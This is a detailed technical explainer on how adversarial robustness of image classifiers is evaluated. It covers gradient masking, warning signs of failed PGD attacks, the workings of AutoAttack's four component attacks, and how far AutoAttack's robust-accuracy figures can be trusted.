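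At a factor of 30, the true class's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and that class's weight in the gradient becomes zero. The second class keeps a tiny nonzero weight. PGD could in principle still use it, because the sign step ignores size, but it would only raise the second logit and would ignore the true class's logit. At a factor of 60, the second class's weight is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

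Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, using 1,000 test images, and divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling restored the gradients, and the same attack then gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. Every adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original, because both networks always give the same label.

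Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, has the same weakness. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues tested it on 100 images of digits and measured 95% accuracy under the original attack. When they skipped the softmax and attacked the logits directly, accuracy fell to 1%.

A margin loss avoids this problem. Its gradient is the sum of the highest wrong-class logit's gradient, weighted by 1, and the true-class logit's gradient, weighted by −1, however confident the model is. The loss still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in theory cause trouble, and AutoAttack includes a loss that removes this dependence on scale.

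### Warning signs

Comparing attacks can expose one that has failed. An attack should succeed at least as often with a larger ε as with a smaller one, with 20 steps as with one, and with access to the gradients as without it, because in each case the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. If the weaker attack succeeds more often, something is wrong with the stronger one. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues both list checks of this kind.

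**Accuracy stays above zero at a huge ε.** With no limit on the changes, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so a working attack should always succeed. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε, increasing ε until accuracy reaches zero. The attack is also probably faulty if accuracy rises as ε grows.

Tramèr and colleagues examined an ensemble defence by Verma and Swami based on error-correcting codes. It kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.5, where no model should do better than guessing, which is right about 10% of the time. Verma and Swami had interpreted the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as ε grew. Their code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in a row, which is numerically very unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary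 functions and used a margin loss, accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five starting points reduced it further, to below 5%.

If single-step FGSM fools a model more often than PGD does, PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum or taking badly chosen steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should mostly move in the attacker's favour, and if it doesn't, a smaller step may help.

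The developers of a defence called Sabre disputed this check in a reply included in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of their evaluation. They argued that iterative attacks need not do better, because the usual implementations keep changing an image after the model has misclassified it. A later step can undo an earlier success, but an evaluator can fix this fault in the attack code by keeping the successful image, so it gives no reason to trust the higher accuracy.

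**An attack without gradients beats PGD.** Mosbach and colleagues also tested the MNIST network with logit squeezing using SPSA, which estimates a direction from the model's outputs at many nearby points. The network's accuracy was 54.1% under SPSA and 70.6% under PGD with default settings. This gap was a sign that default PGD had overstated the network's robustness, but 54.1% was also far too high, since PGD with better settings and 10,000 starts reduced accuracy to 5.0%.

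Small gaps are harder to interpret. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had 92.9% accuracy under the gradient-free attack SPSA and 95.2% under default PGD, although it still had 88.0% under the strongest PGD attack. SPSA had run for 200 iterations and PGD for only 40, which may explain the difference. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, then looking for shared features among the images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. Gradient-free attacks can also fail, particularly on models that make random choices.

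*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) introduced an attack that doesn't use gradient descent and so needs no step size. On the networks tested, it gave robust accuracies similar to those from PGD or significantly lower. Sabre's developers declined to run gradient-free attacks because, they said, their threat model covered only gradient-based ones. This misunderstands threat models, because a white-box attacker can use any method that keeps the perturbation within ε.

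Random guessing is the simplest attack that doesn't use gradients. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within ε of an image. If any of them fools the model where PGD failed, PGD wrongly counted that image as robust.

**More steps still help.** Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. They expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they mention one case that needed a million. The ensemble and the logit-pairing model would both have failed this check at their original settings. A PGD run that cycles through the same points without progress passes it easily, so it makes sense to change the step size and starting point too.

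Carlini and colleagues describe their full checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time failed to meet some items.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these signs into automatic measurements. Their attacks target a chosen wrong class, so a lower loss is better for the attacker.

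| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points very close to the image differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
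| Silent success | The last image in a run doesn't fool the model, but an earlier one did | Keep the best image from the whole run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far improved during the last ten steps by at least 1% of its total range | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified stand-in for the defended model but not the model itself | Attack the whole defence |
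| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a limit on ε | Change the loss |

The evaluator first checks a few images for missing or unstable gradients, since either would make a full attack pointless. After the attack, the evaluator checks the next three indicators, fixes any problems they reveal and reruns the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails for no apparent reason, the evaluator runs the unconstrained test.

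The PGD code in the four most popular Python attack libraries allowed silent success, returning the last image of a run even when an earlier one had fooled the model. This is the behaviour Sabre's developers had in mind, and it can inflate robust accuracy even when the model has no defence.

Pintor and colleagues tested seven defences on 100 images each, and every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Repairing the attacks reduced the defences' accuracies from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. One defence lets only the strongest signals in each layer through, which makes its loss erratic. Predictions were unstable during the original attack on this defence, and on 23% of the images the attack found an adversarial example but discarded it. Fixing these problems and adding steps to the attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 67% to 9%.

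No indicator went off for two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network. These results are encouraging, but Pintor and colleagues chose the defences largely because other researchers had already shown that the evaluations of those defences were wrong. Two sound evaluations are also too few to show how often the indicators raise false alarms.

The unconstrained test may raise many false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD on six robust models, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. With no limit on ε, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The attack clearly had trouble far from the original images. But the test doesn't estimate how many adversarial examples the attack missed within 8/255, where the loss may be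 much easier to increase.

### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack directly. They modify the defended network so that each image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds one.

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed region around the image, and one or more points on its edge.
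2. Run all of them through the defended network, stopping before its last layer, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the clean image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the defence's original attack on this new two-class network.

Each edge point is an allowed change that switches the label, so the network is known to be vulnerable, and if the attack finds no adversarial example, the attack has failed. The rest of the network is unchanged, so whatever hampers the attack on the real defence is likely to hamper it here too. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

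The test also has to be hard enough, because a high score means little if random guessing does nearly as well. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore compare the attack with random guessing, using about as many guesses as the attack makes queries to the model. They make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge points, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. They suggest starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse.

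Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of them, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a test score of 0.04. The evaluation code had left part of the network updating during the attack. With this corrected and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0. The accuracy of the real defence fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

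The other, by Yang and colleagues, includes a detector that rejects suspicious images. Such defences need two tests. In the regular test, the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector accepts, and in the inverted test, one that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may do well on one test by luck, but it should struggle to do well on both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the internal features of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

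Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistake on images the model already got wrong. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified network always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal much.

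Four of the later attacks that broke these defences also failed the test. Their successes are still valid, because a weak attack can be enough to break a weak defence, but failing the test suggests that a better attack might lower the accuracy further. A defence by Mustafa and colleagues had 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under self-tuning PGD, and 0.71% under a third attack, which kept a perfect test score as Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder.

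### What a passed check leaves open

*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that, on its defended models, iterative attacks beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and unbounded attacks reach 100% success. Its conclusion that these tests "confirm that the model is truly robust" doesn't follow, because an attack can beat all the weaker attacks and still miss many adversarial examples within ε. An attack can also stop improving with more steps and still miss some, as PGD did on the ensemble. Pintor and colleagues make the same point about their indicators and compare them to software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

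A smooth loss curve doesn't help much either. Durgule's similar loss curves came from two clothing classifiers, one adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Their average losses levelled off within 20 steps and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. But those accuracies are for attacks at ε = 0.2, while the curves are for attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%. Networks with such similar scores would be expected to have similar curves, so this is weak evidence that loss curves are misleading.

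In the same experiment, Durgule also measured how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, which had the higher robust accuracy. Durgule takes this as a sign that strong robustness doesn't require steady gradients. That may be right, but unsteady gradients could also have made PGD less effective on the network trained at ε = 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy only with PGD, using three starts, so we can't distinguish between the two explanations from these results.

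## What does AutoAttack run, and how does each part work?

Croce and Hein blamed PGD's failures mainly on its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. They also thought that many evaluations used attacks that were too similar. They designed AutoAttack to address all three problems. It runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings, so the user supplies only the model, the labelled images, the norm and ε.

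| Order | Attack | What it searches for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD-CE | High cross-entropy within ε | 1 run of 100 steps |
| 2 | APGD-T | High targeted DLR loss within ε | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per wrong class |
| 3 | FAB-T | The smallest change that causes an error | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per wrong class |
| 4 | Square Attack | High margin loss within ε, without gradients | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

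APGD (Auto-PGD) is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. DLR (difference of logits ratio) is a loss that Croce and Hein designed to replace cross-entropy. They also included two existing attacks, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) and Square Attack, because these attacks work differently from PGD.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD takes steps of the same size whether it has ten steps left or a thousand, and whether or not the loss is still rising. APGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and halves them when progress slows. Each step has two parts:

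$$z^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,(z^{t+1}-x^{t})+(1-\alpha)\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\Big)$$

The step size is now η, and α is a constant equal to 0.75. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, a technique called momentum.

Suppose a colour value was originally 120 and ε is 8/255, so the value can range from 112 to 128. The last step moved it from 120 to 124, and the step size is 4. If the gradient still points upwards, APGD moves the value to 124 + 3 + 1 = 128, the same as plain PGD. If the gradient has reversed, plain PGD goes back to 120 and may start alternating between 120 and 124, while APGD goes to 124 − 3 + 1 = 122.

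The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a colour value across its whole allowed range. APGD then reviews its progress at a series of checkpoints. Croce and Hein set the intervals between them as fractions of the total number of steps. If dⱼ is the length of interval j, then

$$d_1=0.22,\qquad d_{j+1}=\max(d_j-0.03,\;0.06)$$

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 0.06. For 100 steps, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 steps long, so the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

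1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

For example, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss to avoid triggering the first condition. The second condition detects runs that cycle. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then falls back to where it started, 75% of the steps raise the loss but the attack makes no progress.

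After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best point it has found, since small steps are most useful near a promising point. A run that halves its step size at all eight checkpoints ends with a step size of ε/128.

Because the checkpoints are fractions of the total number of steps, a longer run explores for longer. Croce and Hein ran APGD for between 25 and 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended at higher values. PGD with momentum levelled off at lower values than APGD with all seven fixed step sizes tested. An evaluator with time for only 100 steps should therefore plan a 100-step run, because the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run would probably be a weaker attack.

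### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when the logits are large, and the margin loss also depends on their scale. The DLR loss removes this dependence by dividing the margin by a second difference between logits:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The bracketed numbers rank the logits from highest to lowest, so z₍₁₎ is the highest and z₍₃₎ the third-highest. Take the logits (10, 8, 2, 1) again, with the first class correct. The loss is

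$$\frac{8-10}{10-2}=-0.25$$

Multiplying the logits by 30 gives (300, 240, 60, 30), and the loss is

$$\frac{240-300}{300-60}=-0.25$$

Any positive factor cancels in the same way, and a constant added to every logit cancels within both differences. Rescaling or shifting the logits therefore leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged.

The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second-highest would give the loss a zero gradient on every correctly classified image. When the model is right, the true class has the highest logit and the best wrong class has the second-highest, so the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign and the loss would always be −1. With the third-highest logit, the loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. While the model is right, the loss is also higher when the second-highest logit is close to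 the true class's logit and the third-highest is far below.

This formula needs at least three classes. The version aimed at a particular wrong class t needs four:

$$\text{Targeted DLR}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

If the target class t had the third-highest logit, the original denominator would equal the numerator without its minus sign, and the loss would again be stuck at −1. Croce and Hein avoid this by replacing the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. For logits (10, 8, 2, 1), the denominator is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and the loss is −0.24, −0.94 or −1.06 when the target's logit is 8, 2 or 1, respectively.

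Both formulas are undefined if the denominator is zero, which happens in the untargeted version when the top three logits are equal. Torchattacks, a separate Python library with its own version of APGD, adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator to prevent this.

### How much the step rule and the loss each add

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five starts. The table compares APGD with the strongest of the six overall, which used momentum and steps of ε/4.

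| Loss | Average accuracy, best fixed-step PGD | Average accuracy, APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The adaptive step size lowers average accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers it by 5.5 points, so the choice of loss matters more on average. APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on the models with masked gradients where fixed steps of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein liken PGD with steps this large to an informed random search.

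A few models account for much of the 5.5 points. About two of those points come from a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues that replaces cross-entropy in training and is separate from their ensemble defence. Its accuracy was 85.58% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.49% with DLR. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy gave the stronger attack, with accuracy at 44.56% compared with 46.03% for DLR.

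The DLR loss is therefore better seen as protection against bad failures than as a stronger loss in general. It has a similar advantage over the margin loss, which was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better across all the PGD and APGD runs. For models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

### Why nine target classes

An untargeted attack with the DLR loss pushes up whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, but another class may be easier to reach. APGD-T therefore makes a separate run towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image, and any misclassification counts as a success. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet. Because the number of target classes is fixed, the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of classes in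 the dataset.

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeting lowered the measured accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons for APGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. Over the 24 CIFAR-10 models they tested at ε = 8/255, the median reduction for APGD was 2.75 points. The reduction was 1.75 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 12.48 points for a defence by Kim and Wang. On an ImageNet model, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 27.7%.

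The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks, because they had nine runs per image and the untargeted ones had five. But extra random starts usually make little difference on adversarially trained networks, so they probably explain only a small part of the gain. On MNIST, targeting made APGD slightly weaker on six of nine models. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted versions for AutoAttack, because Square Attack was stronger than both the targeted and untargeted versions on that dataset.

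AutoAttack uses the untargeted form of the cross-entropy attack because researchers use that form widely and it gave the best results against defences that make random choices.

### FAB

PGD and APGD search for the highest loss within a chosen ε. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if that change is no larger than ε. A single run of the original version of FAB gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε, while PGD needs a separate run for each.

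Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the idea that the logits change almost linearly over short distances. If they were exactly linear, the boundary between the true class y and a wrong class l would be a flat hyperplane. Its distance from the current point x would be

$$d_l=\frac{|z_l(x)-z_y(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_l(x)-\nabla_x z_y(x)\|_q}$$

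The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which changing the image can close that gap. For an ℓ∞ attack, q is 1 and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For an ℓ2 attack, q is 2 and the denominator is the gradient's Euclidean length.

1. Compute the distance to the boundary with every wrong class and choose the nearest. The targeted version skips this and uses the boundary with its target class.
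2. Find the point on that boundary nearest to the current image, and the point on it nearest to the original image, keeping all colour values between 0 and 1.
3. Take a weighted average of the two, and go slightly further to cross the boundary.
4. If the model misclassifies the new image, save it if it is the closest to the original so far. Then move a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue from there.

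On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the point nearest to the original gets at most 10% of the weight in the third step, and FAB overshoots by 5%. After the last iteration, FAB searches briefly along the line between its best result and the original image for a smaller change. DeepFool, an earlier attack, used the same linear approximation, but it stopped at the classifier's first error and had no step that moved it back towards the original.

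The two-pixel example used earlier for PGD shows the first iteration. The true-class logit led by m = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.47, which is 0.03 at the image (0.50, 0.50). The gradient entries are 2 and −1, and their absolute values sum to 3, so the boundary is 0.03/3 = 0.01 away under the ℓ∞ norm. The nearest point on it is (0.49, 0.51), where the classes tie. The 5% overshoot takes the attack to (0.4895, 0.5105), where m is −0.0015 and the model is wrong. The image is therefore not robust at any ε of 0.0105 or more.

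FAB has no step size to tune. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change the attack's path, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the distance equally. Croce and Hein prove this and illustrate it on the CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues, whose accuracy had depended heavily on the loss. PGD on cross-entropy left the defence with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and larger steps reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the original model without these adjustments.

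FAB was stronger than PGD in some tests and weaker in others. With 100 starts for each attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, average ℓ∞ accuracy was 45.47% under FAB and 46.07% under PGD. The gap was much larger under the ℓ2 norm, at 35.57% against 44.94%, partly because PGD failed badly on one MNIST network. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger under both norms.

The original form of FAB computes the gradient of every logit at each iteration. This takes too much computation when there are many classes, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version, which needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits.

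FAB still depends on useful gradients. One defence discussed earlier passes on only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes its outputs jump as the image changes. Targeted FAB found no adversarial examples for the images that this defence classified correctly.

### Square Attack

Square Attack makes a random change to the image and keeps the change only if the margin loss rises. Optimisation researchers have used this method, called random search, since the 1960s. Andriushchenko and colleagues made it efficient on images by choosing the random changes carefully.

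The ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it moves each colour channel up or down by ε at random. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, add either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square.
3. Clip the values so that none differs from the original by more than ε, and none leaves the valid range.
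4. Ask the model for its scores, and keep the change if the margin loss is higher than before.

After clipping, every value in the square differs from the original image by +ε or −ε, except where that would go past pure black or white. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have nearly all their values at +ε or −ε. The attack stops as soon as the model makes an error.

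The squares shrink during the attack, much as APGD's steps do. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image, the side of the square shrinks from 29 pixels to 4. AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries, so it never reaches the last two halvings in the original schedule, at 6,000 and 8,000.

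Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters across the image. A filter can respond most strongly when the changed patch covers it completely. A 6 × 6 square completely covers a 3 × 3 filter in 16 positions, while a 3 × 12 rectangle with the same area does so in only 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square maximises this count.

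They also measured how much each choice helped, using 1,000 ImageNet images and an ordinary network at ε = 0.05. Every version fooled the network on every image, so the table shows the average number of queries each one needed.

| Version | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 73 |
| Random start instead of stripes | 91 |
| Rectangles instead of squares | 93 |
| A separate random sign for every value in the square | 153 |
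| Scattered pixels instead of squares | 339 |

In the ℓ2 version of Square Attack, a single limit applies to the whole image, so a larger change in one place requires a smaller change somewhere else. The attack picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one, and increases it in the other by the amount this frees up.

Square Attack never uses gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, one run with 20,000 queries reduced accuracy to 2.6%, lower than PGD had after 10,000 starts. AutoAttack allows only 5,000 queries, and a longer search can lower accuracy further. On the defence that FAB failed to break, Croce and Hein measured 20.44% accuracy under Square Attack with AutoAttack's settings. With twice the queries and ten starts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images was 8.0%.

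### How the results combine and what a run costs

AutoAttack first removes the images that the model misclassifies without any attack. It then runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack in that order, each only on the images that no earlier attack has caused the model to misclassify. The reported robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks.

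Against a CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang, APGD-T reduced accuracy to 33.61% and FAB-T reduced it to 31.19% when each ran on the whole test set. The four attacks together reduced it to 29.35%.

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, so it finishes faster on weak models than on robust ones. An image that no attack breaks needs about 200 passes through the network for APGD-CE, 1,800 for APGD-T, 2,700 for FAB-T and 5,000 for Square Attack, or about 9,700 in total, counting forward and backward passes separately. PGD-20 from one start needs about 40.

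In *Less is more?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack adds, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and one A6000 graphics processor. The table shows two of their four models at ε = 8/255. One was adversarially trained with extra images from a generative model, and the other uses a defence that masks its gradients. Each row includes the attacks above it, and the images broken are given as a share of all 1,000.

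| Attacks so far | Robust model: images broken | Passes per image | Time | Masked model: images broken | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 196 | 1.2 min | 65.6% | 142 |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 1,440 | 9.3 min | 76.7% | 610 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 3,290 | 20.9 min | 76.7% | 1,210 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 40.9 min | 86.3% | 1,766 |

At this speed, evaluating the robust model on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take almost seven hours. A larger transformer, also adversarially trained, took 101 minutes for 1,000 images.

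On the robust model, the last two attacks took more than three quarters of the time but caused no further misclassifications. The results were almost the same on the other two adversarially trained models. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two APGD attacks are enough for models that don't mask their gradients. Random starts also made very little difference to the results on these models.

This can save time during development, but an evaluator often can't tell in advance whether a new defence masks its gradients, and Square Attack broke almost another 10% of the images on the masked model. The tests also all used CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine models that Croce and Hein tested, and tied for strongest on the ninth.

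The zeros for FAB-T are partly due to its running after APGD-T, because images that both attacks can break are counted only for APGD-T. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, FAB-T on its own was within about half a point of APGD-T. It is mainly a backup for cases like the Wang and Zhang defence, where it was the strongest single attack.

### The standard, plus and rand versions

*AutoAttack*, the documentation for Croce and Hein's code, describes three ready-made versions. An AutoAttack figure reported without further detail usually refers to the standard version.

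| Attack | Standard | Plus | Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run | 5 runs | 1 run, 20 gradients averaged at each step |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | – | 5 runs | 1 run, 20 gradients averaged at each step |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets | 9 targets | – |
| FAB, untargeted | – | 5 runs | – |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets | 9 targets | – |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries | – |

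The plus version adds more restarts and the untargeted attacks to the standard version, so it takes considerably longer. The standard version changed in August 2020, when the targeted forms of APGD-DLR and FAB replaced the untargeted ones. Robust accuracy figures measured with AutoAttack in the first half of 2020 may therefore be a few points higher than the current version would give.

Since September 2021, the code has also checked for signs that the standard version may be unsuitable, such as a model that gives different outputs for the same image or has too few classes for the targeted attacks. The latest change to the official code was in May 2024, according to a September 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

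The rand version is for models that make random choices, such as adding noise to each image. Each gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attack averages 20 gradients at the same point before each step. FAB works poorly on these models because it stops just past the boundary, where a small random variation can make the model's answer correct again.

Croce and Hein usually also ran a modified Square Attack when they tested randomised defences. It kept a change only if the change helped on average over 20 passes. They classified each attacked image five times and reported the average accuracy. The rand version of AutoAttack leaves out Square Attack, and its code uses a single classification to determine whether an image is broken.

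In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues identify that single classification as a weakness. If the model misclassifies the altered image on that one draw, the code marks the image as broken and the next attack skips it, even if the model would usually classify the altered image correctly. A later attack might have found a change that fools the model almost every time. Liu and colleagues modified the code to account for the randomness when it selects images.

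## Why did AutoAttack become the standard, and how far can its figure be trusted?

AutoAttack's reputation is based largely on one experiment from 2020. Croce and Hein ran it with fixed settings on models from recent defence papers and almost always measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. RobustBench then adopted AutoAttack for its leaderboard, and most papers on robustness now report its results. The evidence that AutoAttack's figure is close to a model's true robust accuracy is weaker, and much of it comes from models that are easy for AutoAttack to test.

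### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image. Of these, 43 were defenses against ℓ∞ attacks and six were defenses against ℓ2 attacks. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained the models with the developers' code. They attacked the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

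AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from a version of PGD with 180 random starts and 200 steps. Some of the papers had used only part of the test set, so small differences may be partly due to sampling, but differences of 30 points are too large for that.

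The new figures also changed the ranking of the defences. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 models with the highest published accuracy at ε = 8/255, along with Mądry and colleagues' network.

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% |

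Three of the four apparent leaders turned out to be less robust than the much older network, so anyone choosing a method from the published figures in early 2020 would probably have picked a bad one.

Croce and Hein got these results without adjusting anything for individual defences. This matters because researchers usually test their own defences. With PGD, they choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and they have little reason to look for the settings that make their model look worst. Even researchers who tried to follow the published advice on evaluation sometimes made mistakes.

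Croce and Hein also used a modified set of attacks to run nine evaluations of defences that make random choices. In all nine, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points.

These results show that AutoAttack was stronger than the attacks in the original papers, some of which were very weak. They don't show how many adversarial examples AutoAttack itself missed.

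### What each attack would have missed alone

Targeted APGD was the most effective of the four attacks. On its own, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for targeted FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. But each of the four did much worse than the best of the others on at least one model.

| Attack | Accuracy on its worst model | Best attack on that model | Shortfall |
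|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 32.34% | 20.44% (Square Attack) | 11.9 points |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% | 20.44% (Square Attack) | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 71.43% | 0.53% (targeted APGD) | 70.9 points |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% (targeted APGD and FAB) | 89.5 points |

Targeted APGD is the safest choice for someone who can run only one attack, because its worst shortfall was under 12 points. That shortfall occurred on the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which passes on only the strongest signals in each layer. Square Attack was the only one of the four attacks that worked well against that defence.

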